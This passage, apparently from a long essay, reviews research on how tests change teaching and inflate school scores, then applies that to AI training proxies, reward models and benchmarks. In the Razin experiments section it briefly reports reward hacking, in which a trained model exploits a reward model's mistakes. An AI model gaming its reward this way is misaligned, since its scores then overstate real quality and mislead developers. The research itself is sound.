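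In 2010, Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed a cheaper alternative, putting audit questions inside the ordinary test. Some would cover neglected content and others would present familiar content in an unfamiliar way. If a school's students did much better on the usual questions than on these, that would suggest inflation. Early trials detected some inflation, but a test has room for only a few extra questions, so the estimates may be too unreliable to judge a single school. Testers may also need two or three years to notice which patterns teachers are exploiting. By then, the baseline scores may already be inflated, in which case testers can only find out whether inflation is worse in some schools than in others. Ho and Polikoff add that audit questions may be costly, since the ordinary test may leave out the neglected content because it is expensive to assess.

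## What studies of school and language tests have found

A systemically valid test must change teaching, and the new teaching must develop the skill being tested. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. Language-testing specialists have observed classes to see whether a new examination changes the lessons, but they have seldom measured whether students learned more. Economists and measurement specialists have compared scores across tests and states, usually without observing lessons.

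### Whether tests change teaching

For a long time, people took washback for granted. Bailey (1999), in *Washback in Language Testing*, quotes several researchers who complained that everyone asserted it and hardly anyone had looked for it. Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall pointed out that the idea contained many separate claims, some of which might be true and others false. In 1993 they listed fifteen:

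- A test influences teaching (1) and learning (2).
- It influences what teachers teach (3), how they teach (4), what learners learn (5) and how they learn (6).
- It influences the rate and sequence of teaching (7) and of learning (8), and the degree and depth of teaching (9) and of learning (10).
- It influences attitudes to the content and method of teaching and learning (11).
- Tests with important consequences have washback (12), and tests without them have none (13).
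- Tests have washback on all learners and teachers (14), or only on some of them (15).

The same two researchers studied a new national examination in English, the O-level, in Sri Lankan secondary schools. Over three years, they and a team of local observers made six rounds of classroom visits in five areas, some before the examination was introduced and some after. The early visits made a good baseline because the teachers knew almost nothing about the examination. Those who claimed to know something gave vague or confused accounts.

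In *Examining Washback* (1992), Wall and Alderson reported on two rounds of these visits, along with interviews, questionnaires and analyses of tests. They found both good and bad washback on the content of lessons and on how teachers designed their own tests, but none on teaching methods. These findings supported the third hypothesis and counted against the fourth. Wall described much the same pattern in 1996, and added that the examination had done little or nothing to change how teachers marked their pupils' work.

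There were no similar schools without the new examination for comparison, so something else might have changed the content of lessons over the three years. It is harder to explain the result for teaching methods this way, since they hardly changed. Many teachers had received too little training to understand the approach of their textbooks, and some had never seen the official guide to the examination. They seemed willing to do what the examination demanded but didn't know what that was. Wall and Alderson concluded that an examination can't reinforce a way of teaching that teachers haven't been prepared for.

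Liying Cheng had a neater comparison in Hong Kong, where a revised English examination replaced reading aloud with role play and group discussion. For a while, some teachers were preparing one class for the old version and another for the new, so she could watch the same person teach both. In a survey, 84 per cent of teachers had said they would change their methods. In lessons for the new version, reading aloud disappeared, and discussions and oral presentations took up more time. But according to Bailey, the roles of teachers and students hardly changed. Cheng saw bigger differences between teachers than in any one teacher over time.

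Two small studies also found large differences between teachers. In Japan, Yoshinori Watanabe observed two men who each taught two examination classes, one of which emphasised translation and grammar. One teacher changed his approach to suit the class, while the other taught a lot of grammar and translation in both. Watanabe had observed one of them six months before the examinations and the other about a month before, which might explain part of the difference. Alderson and Liz Hamp-Lyons compared two American teachers' classes for the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, with their ordinary English classes. Students in the TOEFL classes took more practice tests, worked in pairs less and laughed less, but the two teachers differed from each other at least as much as the two kinds of class did. These results favour the fifteenth hypothesis over the fourteenth, but they come from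 only four teachers.

Evidence from Israel gives some support to the hypotheses about consequences. When the country introduced a test of Arabic in 1988, teachers stopped teaching new material and replaced textbooks with worksheets copied from the previous year's test. Preparation faded once they realised that the results didn't affect them personally. When Elana Shohamy and her colleagues surveyed 62 students some years later, 86 per cent said their class did nothing special to prepare, while 54 per cent of the older students facing a high-stakes English examination reported intense preparation. Stakes may not explain the whole difference, because Arabic also had low prestige, which the test was partly meant to raise. But the change in the Arabic classes over time is decent evidence that teachers stop responding to a test once they find they can ignore it.

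The inspectors responsible for the English examination told Shohamy that its effect on teaching had been tremendous. Of the 50 students she surveyed, 68 per cent thought the examination promoted learning to a large extent, but only 34 per cent thought it had done much for their own English. Nobody gave the students a different test to check these opinions.

Ho and Polikoff reviewed the American research in 2025 and concluded that state standards and tests had changed instruction modestly in the intended direction. Teachers say in surveys that their lessons match the standards, but observers often see a weaker match. Some researchers instead ask teachers which topics they taught and compare the answers with an analysis of the standards. They find that alignment is low but has generally risen, especially in mathematics. Hardly anyone has measured the causal effect on teaching, because good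 measures of teaching don't exist on a large enough scale. There is more evidence of side effects, such as schools taking time from untested subjects or spending lessons on practice tests.

Schools may also change which students they teach most carefully. When a school's rating depends on how many students pass, the school gains nothing by helping a student who would pass or fail regardless. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach studied Chicago before and after two such schemes began. They ranked students by achievement and found the largest gains in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. The top tenth gained little or nothing, and the bottom two tenths stayed the same or got worse, as the National Research Council reports. Ho and Polikoff mention other studies of achievement data that did not find this pattern, so schools probably don't respond this way everywhere.

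### Whether rising scores overstate learning

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tested third-graders in a large, poor urban district in the United States. Until 1986, the district had used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers called Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's median score. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C again to 840 students in 36 schools.

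They reported scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was the national median for a third-grader in spring, and each tenth of a point stood for a month of the school year. In mathematics, the median school scored as follows:

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, the district's usual test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
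| 1990 | C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

The published results showed a fall when the test changed and then a recovery of about six months. But the students of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986 on the test that the earlier students had been preparing for. Test publishers calculate grade equivalents by comparing scores with those of a national sample, called the norms, and the norms for Test C were seven years older than those for Test B. With newer norms, the 1990 score on Test C fell to 3.7, six months below the score on Test B.

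To check whether students did worse on Test C because they didn't try on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the real one. Those students' scores were within a month of their official results in every subject, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap on Test C. Koretz and colleagues acknowledged that extra practice could have raised these scores and hidden some loss of effort. The results also suggest that teachers had not simply drilled the exact questions, because the students' preparation carried over to new questions in the style of Test B, though much less well to Test C.

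An influx of poorer or more disadvantaged students could also have lowered the district's scores. Schools where minority enrolment rose did tend to lose more ground on Test C, with correlations of up to 0.31 in size. But average minority enrolment barely changed, so it can't account for the overall decline.

A third possibility is that Test C covered mathematics the district had sensibly stopped teaching. To check this, the researchers wrote another test that matched the content of Test B and the district's curriculum, but used open questions and questions with several right answers. They expected these questions to be harder for everyone, so they set the scale using students in two other districts where Test B did not carry high stakes. The district's students still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics than on Test B, and 7 points lower in reading. Since the content was the same,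 the gap in mathematics suggests that much of the students' advantage on Test B came from familiarity with its format.

The averages hide large differences between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Five others did slightly better on Test C.

Reading scores were less consistent. They dropped by eight months when Test B arrived and rose by only one month over the next three years. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. This fits the researchers' explanation fairly well, because there had been little gain that could be inflated. But reading scores on Test C had also fallen four months since 1986, which suggests that some of the 1986 scores had come from preparation for that test.

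The critical article *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the study does not identify the district or the tests. This makes the study harder to check, but the researchers had little choice because they had promised confidentiality. Another district withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political risk of being identified.

The study is good evidence that this district's mathematics scores overstated what its students knew. It can't show whether high-stakes testing made students better or worse at mathematics, because there was no comparison district without such testing and no unfamiliar test in 1986. Students did take an unfamiliar test in 1987, when Test B was new, and again in 1990, when the researchers brought back Test C. The two tests had similar norms, and the median school scored 3.7 both times. Mathematics achievement may therefore have hardly changed while published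 scores rose by six months, but the two scales differ too much for a firm conclusion.

### State scores and the national assessment

Comparisons with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, cover many more students. Kentucky introduced a state test with high stakes for schools in the early 1990s, and scores rose quickly. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the gains from 1992 to 1994 with the state's NAEP results. According to the National Research Council, very large gains in fourth-grade reading on the state test did not appear on NAEP at all. In mathematics, Kentucky's NAEP gains were about a quarter the size of its state test gains. Large high school gains on the state test also did not appear on the ACT college admission test.

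Differences in content are a weaker explanation here than usual, because Kentucky had designed its test partly to reflect NAEP's frameworks. Teachers also doubted the gains. More than half said that familiarity with the test had contributed "a great deal" to higher scores in their schools, and more than half said the same of practice tests and preparation materials. Only 16 per cent said so of broad improvements in knowledge and skill. A survey in Maryland produced similar answers, and a study of Texas found similar evidence of inflated scores.

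Ho and Polikoff collect other comparisons that also show smaller gains on NAEP. The table gives the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.25 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| Comparison | Gain on state tests | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| 26 states, 2003 to 2005 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Four states, mathematics, 1992 to 2003, per year | 0.09 | 0.05 |
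| Four states, reading, 1992 to 2003, per year | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| New York, eighth-grade mathematics, 2005 to 2009 | more than 0.5 | less than 0.1 |

Students may have started trying harder on the state tests, but the New York gap is too large to explain easily by effort alone. Gains carried over much better in the four-state mathematics figures, where more than half of the state gain also appeared on NAEP.

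Judging by NAEP results, about a quarter of Kentucky's mathematics gain on its new state test looks like learning. But Kentucky's NAEP gains were typical of other states in the same years, so the comparison provides no evidence that the new test produced that learning.

### Whether high-stakes testing raises learning

The No Child Left Behind Act, which the US Congress passed in 2001, made it possible to estimate such an effect. It required every state to test students in reading and mathematics and to set targets that rose until 2014, when all students were supposed to be proficient. Schools that kept missing their targets first received a label, then had to let students transfer or offer them tutoring, and could eventually be closed or taken over by the state.

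Some states already had systems like this, so the law changed less for them. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared the change in NAEP scores after the law in these states with the change in states that were new to school accountability. Suppose scores were rising by one point a year in both groups before the law, and afterwards rose by one point a year in the first group and two in the second. The estimated effect of accountability would be the extra point a year.

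According to Ho and Polikoff, Dee and Jacob found an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary school mathematics. In 2015 Manyee Wong and her colleagues found a similar effect in elementary mathematics, a statistically significant effect in middle school mathematics, and weaker evidence of an effect in elementary reading. Other combinations of grade and subject showed no clear effect.

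The method removes the effects of anything that affected both groups of states equally, such as a national recession or a change in NAEP itself, but not of anything that changed only in the states new to accountability. Its estimate also combines the effects of everything the law brought to those states, including new tests, published results and the threat of sanctions. A separate study found that the law had raised teachers' salaries, which may also have helped. Few students transferred or took up the tutoring, so those measures probably don't explain much of the gain. But the threat of closure might have made schools work harder, even if states seldom carried it out.

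These results are much more convincing than a rise in state scores, because NAEP served as an audit test, with few direct consequences for teachers. But if coaching for the state test also raised NAEP scores, that gain would count as learning in these studies.

The National Research Council was more pessimistic in its 2011 report. It judged that effects on relevant low-stakes tests tended to be small and were "effectively zero for a number of programs", and noted that the programmes had not brought the United States close to the highest-achieving countries. Ho and Polikoff are more positive, partly because many of the favourable results come from newer studies with better methods. They also disagree about what counts as small. They think an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is worth having, particularly if it accumulates over several grades, though it wouldn't close the gap with the leading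 countries. Both sides could still accept that accountability probably raised elementary mathematics achievement by a useful amount and did much less in reading.

It has done little to close the gaps between groups of students, which was one of the law's main aims. One study of North Carolina found that it narrowed the gap between black and white students by 4 to 10 per cent.

Another kind of study compares schools that just missed a target with schools that just met it. Schools just on either side of the cutoff should be much alike, so any later difference probably comes from the label and its consequences. Researchers using this method found benefits in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, essentially none in Louisiana and Michigan, and none or slight harm in New York State. In New York City, where schools received letter grades, students gained when their school narrowly got an F rather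 than a D, but lost when it narrowly got a D rather than a C.

These comparisons are strong evidence about the effects of pressure from a bad rating. But schools on both sides of the cutoff took the same test, so the comparisons can't show how that test affected teaching. If they use the same state test to measure achievement, they also can't separate learning from score inflation.

David Deming and his colleagues avoided the problem of score inflation by following Texas students into adulthood. In the 1990s, high schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label raised their scores on the state's examinations. Their students were also more likely to attend and finish college, and they earned more at 25. Coaching for a particular question format is unlikely to produce these later gains. In higher-performing schools, however, accountability had a negative effect, which the researchers attributed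 to schools moving low-scoring students into categories exempt from the tests, such as special education.

Tests with consequences for students have a worse record. Ho and Polikoff find no sign that graduation examinations raise achievement on standardised tests or affect how people do in the labour market. Such examinations modestly reduce graduation rates, mainly among black students and those with very low scores, and in states with harder examinations. Policies that hold back young children who fail a test can raise their later scores, though the size of the gain depends on whether researchers compare them with children of the same age or in the same grade. The long-term benefits appear close to zero. A 2024 study found that the push to evaluate teachers partly by their students' scores, which the Obama administration promoted, had no effect on achievement nationwide.

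### Separating the test from what came with it

Very little of this evidence supports systemic validity in Frederiksen and Collins's strict sense. The classroom studies rarely measured learning. The No Child Left Behind studies did, but they estimated the average effect of a law under which each state chose its own test. Some of those tests may have encouraged excellent teaching and others mostly drill, but researchers can't identify which from the average effect.

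The closest case comes from Arthur Hughes's study of a Turkish university where students had to learn English before starting their degrees. The university introduced a new test based on what undergraduates had to do in English. The teachers protested that their students couldn't cope, although they had supposedly been preparing them for those tasks. In previous years, fewer than half the students had reached the standard their subject required. In the first year of the new test, 72 per cent reached the standard for liberal arts and education, which was higher than the standards for other subjects, and this rose to 83 per cent after a summer school.

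Hughes measured this improvement with the Michigan Test, an established test of English, rather than with the new one. Bailey found no other study of washback in language testing that had shown gains in learning linked to a test. Hughes's study is better evidence than the story of the Navy gunnery schools because it includes a separate measure of the skill. But it compares one year's students with earlier ones, and the university had also introduced a new syllabus, new textbooks, teacher training and the summer courses.

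The test may have caused some of those changes. Hughes thought that it had forced teachers to consider seriously how to prepare students for their degrees. If it also led them to demand better textbooks, the benefit of those books is part of the effect Frederiksen and Collins had in mind. But the university might have bought the books regardless of the test, and a comparison with earlier students can't show which happened.

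A better study would vary the test and keep the stakes the same. Suppose an education ministry wants to replace a grammar examination with an essay examination, and can also afford to train some teachers. It divides 200 schools at random into four equal groups, publishes every school's results in the same way, and after three years gives all the students an unannounced writing task. The average marks might look like this:

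| | Grammar examination | Essay examination |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50 | 51 |
| Training | 53 | 60 |

Without training, the essay examination improves writing by 1 point, and with training it improves it by 7. If the ministry had introduced both everywhere at the same time, it would have seen a rise of 10 points and might have credited all of it to the examination. If it had introduced only the examination, it might have decided that examinations don't affect learning. This pattern is plausible because teachers in the Sri Lankan study were willing to follow the new examination, but many didn't know how.

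## Applying the criterion to the tasks and rewards that train AI

A study that randomly assigns different examinations to schools takes years and needs a ministry's cooperation, but AI developers can run a similar experiment on copies of a model. Suppose a company wants a model that writes good five-page arguments. It can't pay people to mark every essay the model writes during training, so it uses a training proxy, a task with a scoring rule that stands in for the work the company wants. The target capability is the ability that training on the proxy should produce.

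The company is considering two proxies. One is a large set of grammar questions like the university's, which a verifier can mark. The other is a set of short essays, which a reward model scores. Frederiksen and Collins's criterion would favour whichever makes the model better at writing long arguments. To state this exactly, fix a starting model, a training method and a budget of computing time. Let P be the proxy and P₀ another proxy to compare it with. Then:

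effect of P = target capability after training on P − target capability after training on P₀

Suppose the starting model averages 40 on an audit test of long essays. One copy trains on the grammar questions and reaches 44, and another trains on the short essays and reaches 53. The effect of training on the short essays rather than the grammar questions is 9 points. The first copy's score on grammar questions may have risen from 60 to 95, but that isn't part of the calculation.

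The comparison is needed because almost any training might improve a model's essays a little, for example by making the model more likely to finish them. If a third copy trained on arithmetic also reached 44, the grammar questions apparently taught nothing specific to writing.

### Students and models

Frederiksen and Collins were writing about schools, so applying their criterion to AI training is an analogy. The analogy works best for showing that a test caused the changes that followed it, which research on schools does poorly. A developer can copy the starting model exactly, train the copies side by side and change only the proxy. In a school, other things can change during the study, such as a teacher leaving. Because a model's attempts vary at random, the developer should still train several copies on each proxy and compare the averages.

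This addresses much of Messick's worry about attribution, but it shows only the effect of the proxy's task and scoring combined. The short essays might have worked better because essays are better practice than grammar questions, or because the reward model gave more informative scores than the verifier. To find out, the company would have to vary the task and the scoring separately. The company also still needs a good measure of long essays, which copying the model doesn't provide.

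Students and models also respond to a test differently. A student who hears in September about an essay examination in June can start writing essays that week, before anyone has marked one. Reinforcement learning acts only on what the model tries. If a model attempts a problem eight times and every attempt scores zero, the scores provide no basis for favouring one attempt over another. A proxy that rewards exactly the right skill can therefore teach nothing if the model never shows that skill. Some models write about what a scorer might reward before they answer, much as a student studies past papers, but training still strengthens only what they go on to do.

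Incentives also work differently for an AI model. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student looks for the points that take the least effort, but what a model learns depends mostly on how likely it already is to do something and how well that scores. A coaching company can sell a stock essay to students who would never have thought of it, whereas a model has to come across such a trick on its own. But it may make millions of attempts, and each success makes the trick a little more likely next time.

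The last difference is that a reward acts on the model directly, without a teacher in between. In Sri Lanka, many teachers didn't know how to prepare students for the test, and a reward can't fail for that reason. But a teacher can also protect students from a bad test by setting essays it doesn't require, because she thinks they matter. Nothing in the training procedure does that. Developers do part of a teacher's job when they choose the tasks, their order and when to stop, but they also have to worry about their own tests, the public benchmarks.

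### Judging a reward by what the learner becomes

Reinforcement learning researchers had a version of this idea before language models became important. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, 2009) separated a designer's goal, called fitness, from the reward that an artificial agent learns from. It defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness over a given range of environments. In one simulation, fitness depended only on how often the agent was not hungry, but the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best rewards they found also took thirst into account. The agent did better with a reward that differed from the designer's goal because it had limited time to learn.

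The closest precedent for studying a proxy's effect is more recent work on reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model stands in for people's judgments. Developers usually evaluate it by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the same order as a "ground truth" reward, which is assumed to measure perfectly what people want. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a second property matters besides accuracy.

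They call it reward variance. Take one prompt and let the model answer it many times. The reward variance is the average squared distance between each answer's reward and the mean reward. It is large when the reward model clearly separates the answers that this particular model tends to give. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, and two reward models score them:

| | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
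|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Second answer | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Third answer | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Fourth answer | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.125 |

Reward model A ranks every pair correctly, but it scores every answer very close to the average. Training makes an answer more likely to the extent that it scores above average, so A hardly changes the model being trained. Reward model B makes two mistakes, but it strongly shifts the model from the two worse answers towards the two better ones.

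Razin and colleagues proved that the time a model needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. B's variance is a thousand times A's, so this minimum time is ten times longer under A. The result holds for any model that writes one word or word fragment at a time, as language models do.

Their next theorem shows that, for any starting model, a perfectly accurate reward model can make a given improvement take arbitrarily long. An almost completely inaccurate one can produce the same improvement fairly quickly, as long as the starting model sometimes gives a good enough answer. The inaccurate reward model scores one good answer far above all the others. It can rank the others wrongly because the model being trained soon settles on the good one. If there are a thousand possible answers, this reward model may put only 0.2 per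 cent of pairs in the right order.

A third theorem shows that a ranking of reward models that is right for one learner can be wrong for another, even if the two learners start out equally good. Suppose there are two equally good ways to answer a question, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A learner that sometimes answers in the first way learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a learner that sometimes answers in the second way.

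The proofs of the second and third theorems use a simplified model in which every possible answer has its own adjustable number. All three proofs assume that the training procedure can calculate exactly how to change the model, whereas real training estimates this from a sample of answers. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach well and others badly, but this doesn't mean that accuracy is bad.

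In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the scores to raise a low variance did not change their results. Multiplying A's scores by about 32 would give them the same variance as B's, but it would also magnify the random error that comes from estimating the best change from a few answers.

### The experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing high-quality reward model as the ground truth, because it was easier to consult than human judges. They trained five reward models to imitate it. These differed in how many of their training examples were answers from Pythia, the 2.8-billion-parameter language model they would later be used to train. The rest came from a public dataset. The researchers made a sixth reward model by squeezing the ground truth's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows two of the five,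 the squeezed version and the ground truth, with all rewards put on the same scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned only from the dataset | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

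The squeezed reward improved Pythia's answers much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect reward models improved the answers more than the ground truth did. With longer training, gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse, because Pythia learned to exploit their mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it resembles score inflation in schools.

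After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and 0.94 with a measure that averaged variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but uninformative, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that accuracy alone predicted improvement poorly.

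Another experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models, and the best reward model depended on which model was being trained. One reward model had the highest variance for every model trained, and it produced the largest rise in its own scores. It was also inaccurate, so it didn't produce the largest rise in true quality.

These results justify fixing the starting model, method and budget when defining a proxy's effect. The best reward model depended on the learner, and an imperfect one could do better early in training and worse later. The method matters because developers can also use a reward model without training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there, however close together its scores are.

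They also limit how far AI training can rely on Messick's advice to pursue validity and expect good washback to follow. The squeezed reward measures quality as well as a ranking can, but a model trained on it learns poorly. A school examination can fail similarly if it is so hard that a beginner scores zero whether or not she has improved.

### Mistakes that help

If a reward model can teach well despite its mistakes, some mistakes must be harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, identifies which ones. Mistakes about answers that the model being trained almost never gives have very little effect on training. The familiar harmful mistake is a high score for a bad answer, but some mistakes improve training.

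In the simplest case they analyse, training pushes each answer up or down by its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 2 per cent of the time, a passable one 30 per cent of the time and a worthless one the rest of the time. An accurate scorer gives these answers 1, 0.8 and 0 respectively. The average reward is 0.26, so the push is 0.015 for the excellent answer and 0.16 for the passable one. The passable answer gets about eleven times the push, despite its lower score, because it is much more common, and the model may keep giving mostly that answer for a long time. If the scorer wrongly gives the passable answer 0, the average falls to 0.02. The excellent answer then gets a push of 0.02 and the passable one a slight push downwards.

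Shang and colleagues tried this on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start its response with a verb. One scheme gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing scheme taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some cases partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing scoring failed, so developers can't adopt the stricter scheme everywhere.

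### Predicting which reward models teach well

Training a language model with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers would like a cheap test that predicts the result. Benchmarks for reward models offer one. They typically contain prompts with good and bad answers and measure how often the reward model scores the good one higher.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores on such a benchmark with their performance in both uses. For best-of-N sampling, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to every question, and their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The researchers then used 17 reward models for training. Low benchmark scores identified the poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers gave poor results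 because they had been built from a different model from the one being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model, rather than use the reward model itself.

In the terms used for school tests, the benchmark predicted the measuring use of a reward model well and the influencing use badly. Other recent studies mostly agree. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that the reward models' accuracy had a correlation below 0.4 with the language models' improvement, and sometimes a negative one. Their adjusted measure, which ignores some harmless mistakes, usually had a higher correlation, but still below 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of how well reward models handle individual users' preferences. The benchmarks' rankings of reward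 models had correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 with the rankings after training.

Another kind of scorer is a language model that compares two texts and gives a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained some of these judges to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. But when the judges were used to train models to write stories, those that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

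Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not explain the result. The final measure of quality was another AI model, trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with 79 per cent of the votes on stories it hadn't seen. It too answered without reasoning, and might have favoured writers trained by judges like itself. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

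One of their comparisons shows how much the length of training can matter. They rated the writers with Elo scores, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. A writer taught by a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a writer taught by an untrained version of the same judge had 542. A developer who compared the writers only at step 460 would have chosen the untrained judge, although stopping earlier with the trained one would have given a much better writer.

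Some results are more encouraging for tests that don't require training a model. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a judge's verdicts predicted training results only weakly, but a score that also checked the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), models scored the individual steps of longer tasks, such as finding a product on a simulated shopping site. The kind of judgment that best distinguished useful steps from useless ones was also the best for training. So a better measure can also be better for training, particularly if it can distinguish between the things the model actually does. But no such test yet seems reliable enough to replace training a model and looking at the result.

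### Benchmarks that steer developers

Most public benchmarks are meant only to measure AI models, but they also influence training, because developers choose data and methods that they expect to raise scores. This is washback, with developers responding to benchmarks as schools respond to examinations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks help determine which improvements people consider useful and which research comes next.

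Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles introducing them offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students sit AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore wouldn't show how well a model handles larger numbers, which is a case of construct underrepresentation. If such a benchmark becomes important, a developer can neglect arithmetic with large numbers without lowering its model's score.

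Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticizes researchers for often reporting benchmark scores as capabilities. Scores can rise because a model saw the questions during training or because a company published only its best results. Benchmark names can also mislead. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks for the same ability. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias score companies report for a new model. A company could make its model better at reasoning, see the BBQ score improve, and conclude that it had reduced bias.

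These studies are mainly about what benchmarks measure. Bean and colleagues list several kinds of validity, including content, predictive and discriminant validity, but not Messick's consequential aspect. A benchmark that ranks current models perfectly could still encourage bad training of later ones, as the grammar test encouraged drill. To study that, researchers would have to find out what developers did because of the benchmark. They can't copy the AI industry, as they can a model, and give each copy a different benchmark, so Messick's worry about attribution applies again at the industry level.

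### The Fields medallists' complaint

Mathematicians have made the most prominent complaint about a benchmark's effects. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark.

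The medallists argue that famous problems were worth solving because, for a long time, a solution was a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI can now produce a solution without the rest of this process. Companies often rush to announce results, the medallists say, with no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

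The declaration also says that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. This is close to Frederiksen and Collins's criterion, because the problem's value lies in what the student learns to do by working on it. A computer-checked proof of the same result would not replace the student's own attempt.

Messick's rule helps to sort these harms. A count of solved problems leaves out clear explanation and proper credit, so a company can skip both without lowering its score. If the count is meant to measure progress in mathematics as the medallists understand it, that omission is a fault in the measure. But if a company claims only that its model can solve hard problems, the solutions are good evidence, and damage to the profession is a matter of policy. The same problems might also be excellent training for a model, even if the race to solve them is bad for mathematicians.

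Some mathematicians dispute the medallists' view of what mathematics is for. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers and understood the topic much better when he met it again in class. However, he doesn't accept that understanding is the primary goal for everyone. Some mathematicians want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, and he doesn't put understanding first himself. In Koretz's terms, mathematicians disagree about the inference weights, so they will disagree about how far a count of solved problems overstates progress.

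Two other replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that machine-made proofs add to their tools. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they missed a chance to criticise their own institutions. Universities hire people by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. Mathematicians had rewarded output for decades before machines became good at producing it, so he wishes the declaration had pushed for changes in how the profession rewards its members.

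## What models learn from checkable substitute tasks

A count of solved problems appeals to AI companies partly because a computer can check each solution, and mathematics has become a popular training proxy for the same reason. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that checking an answer often means checking a single number or expression. But most people who use a language model want something with no answer key, such as a letter, an explanation or advice. Several research groups have trained copies of the same model on different proxies to see which abilities improve.

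### Changing the task and the reward separately

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on a verifier's scores. Developers mostly use RLVR for mathematics and code, and use reward models for conversation, so a comparison of the two methods usually changes both the task and the scoring.

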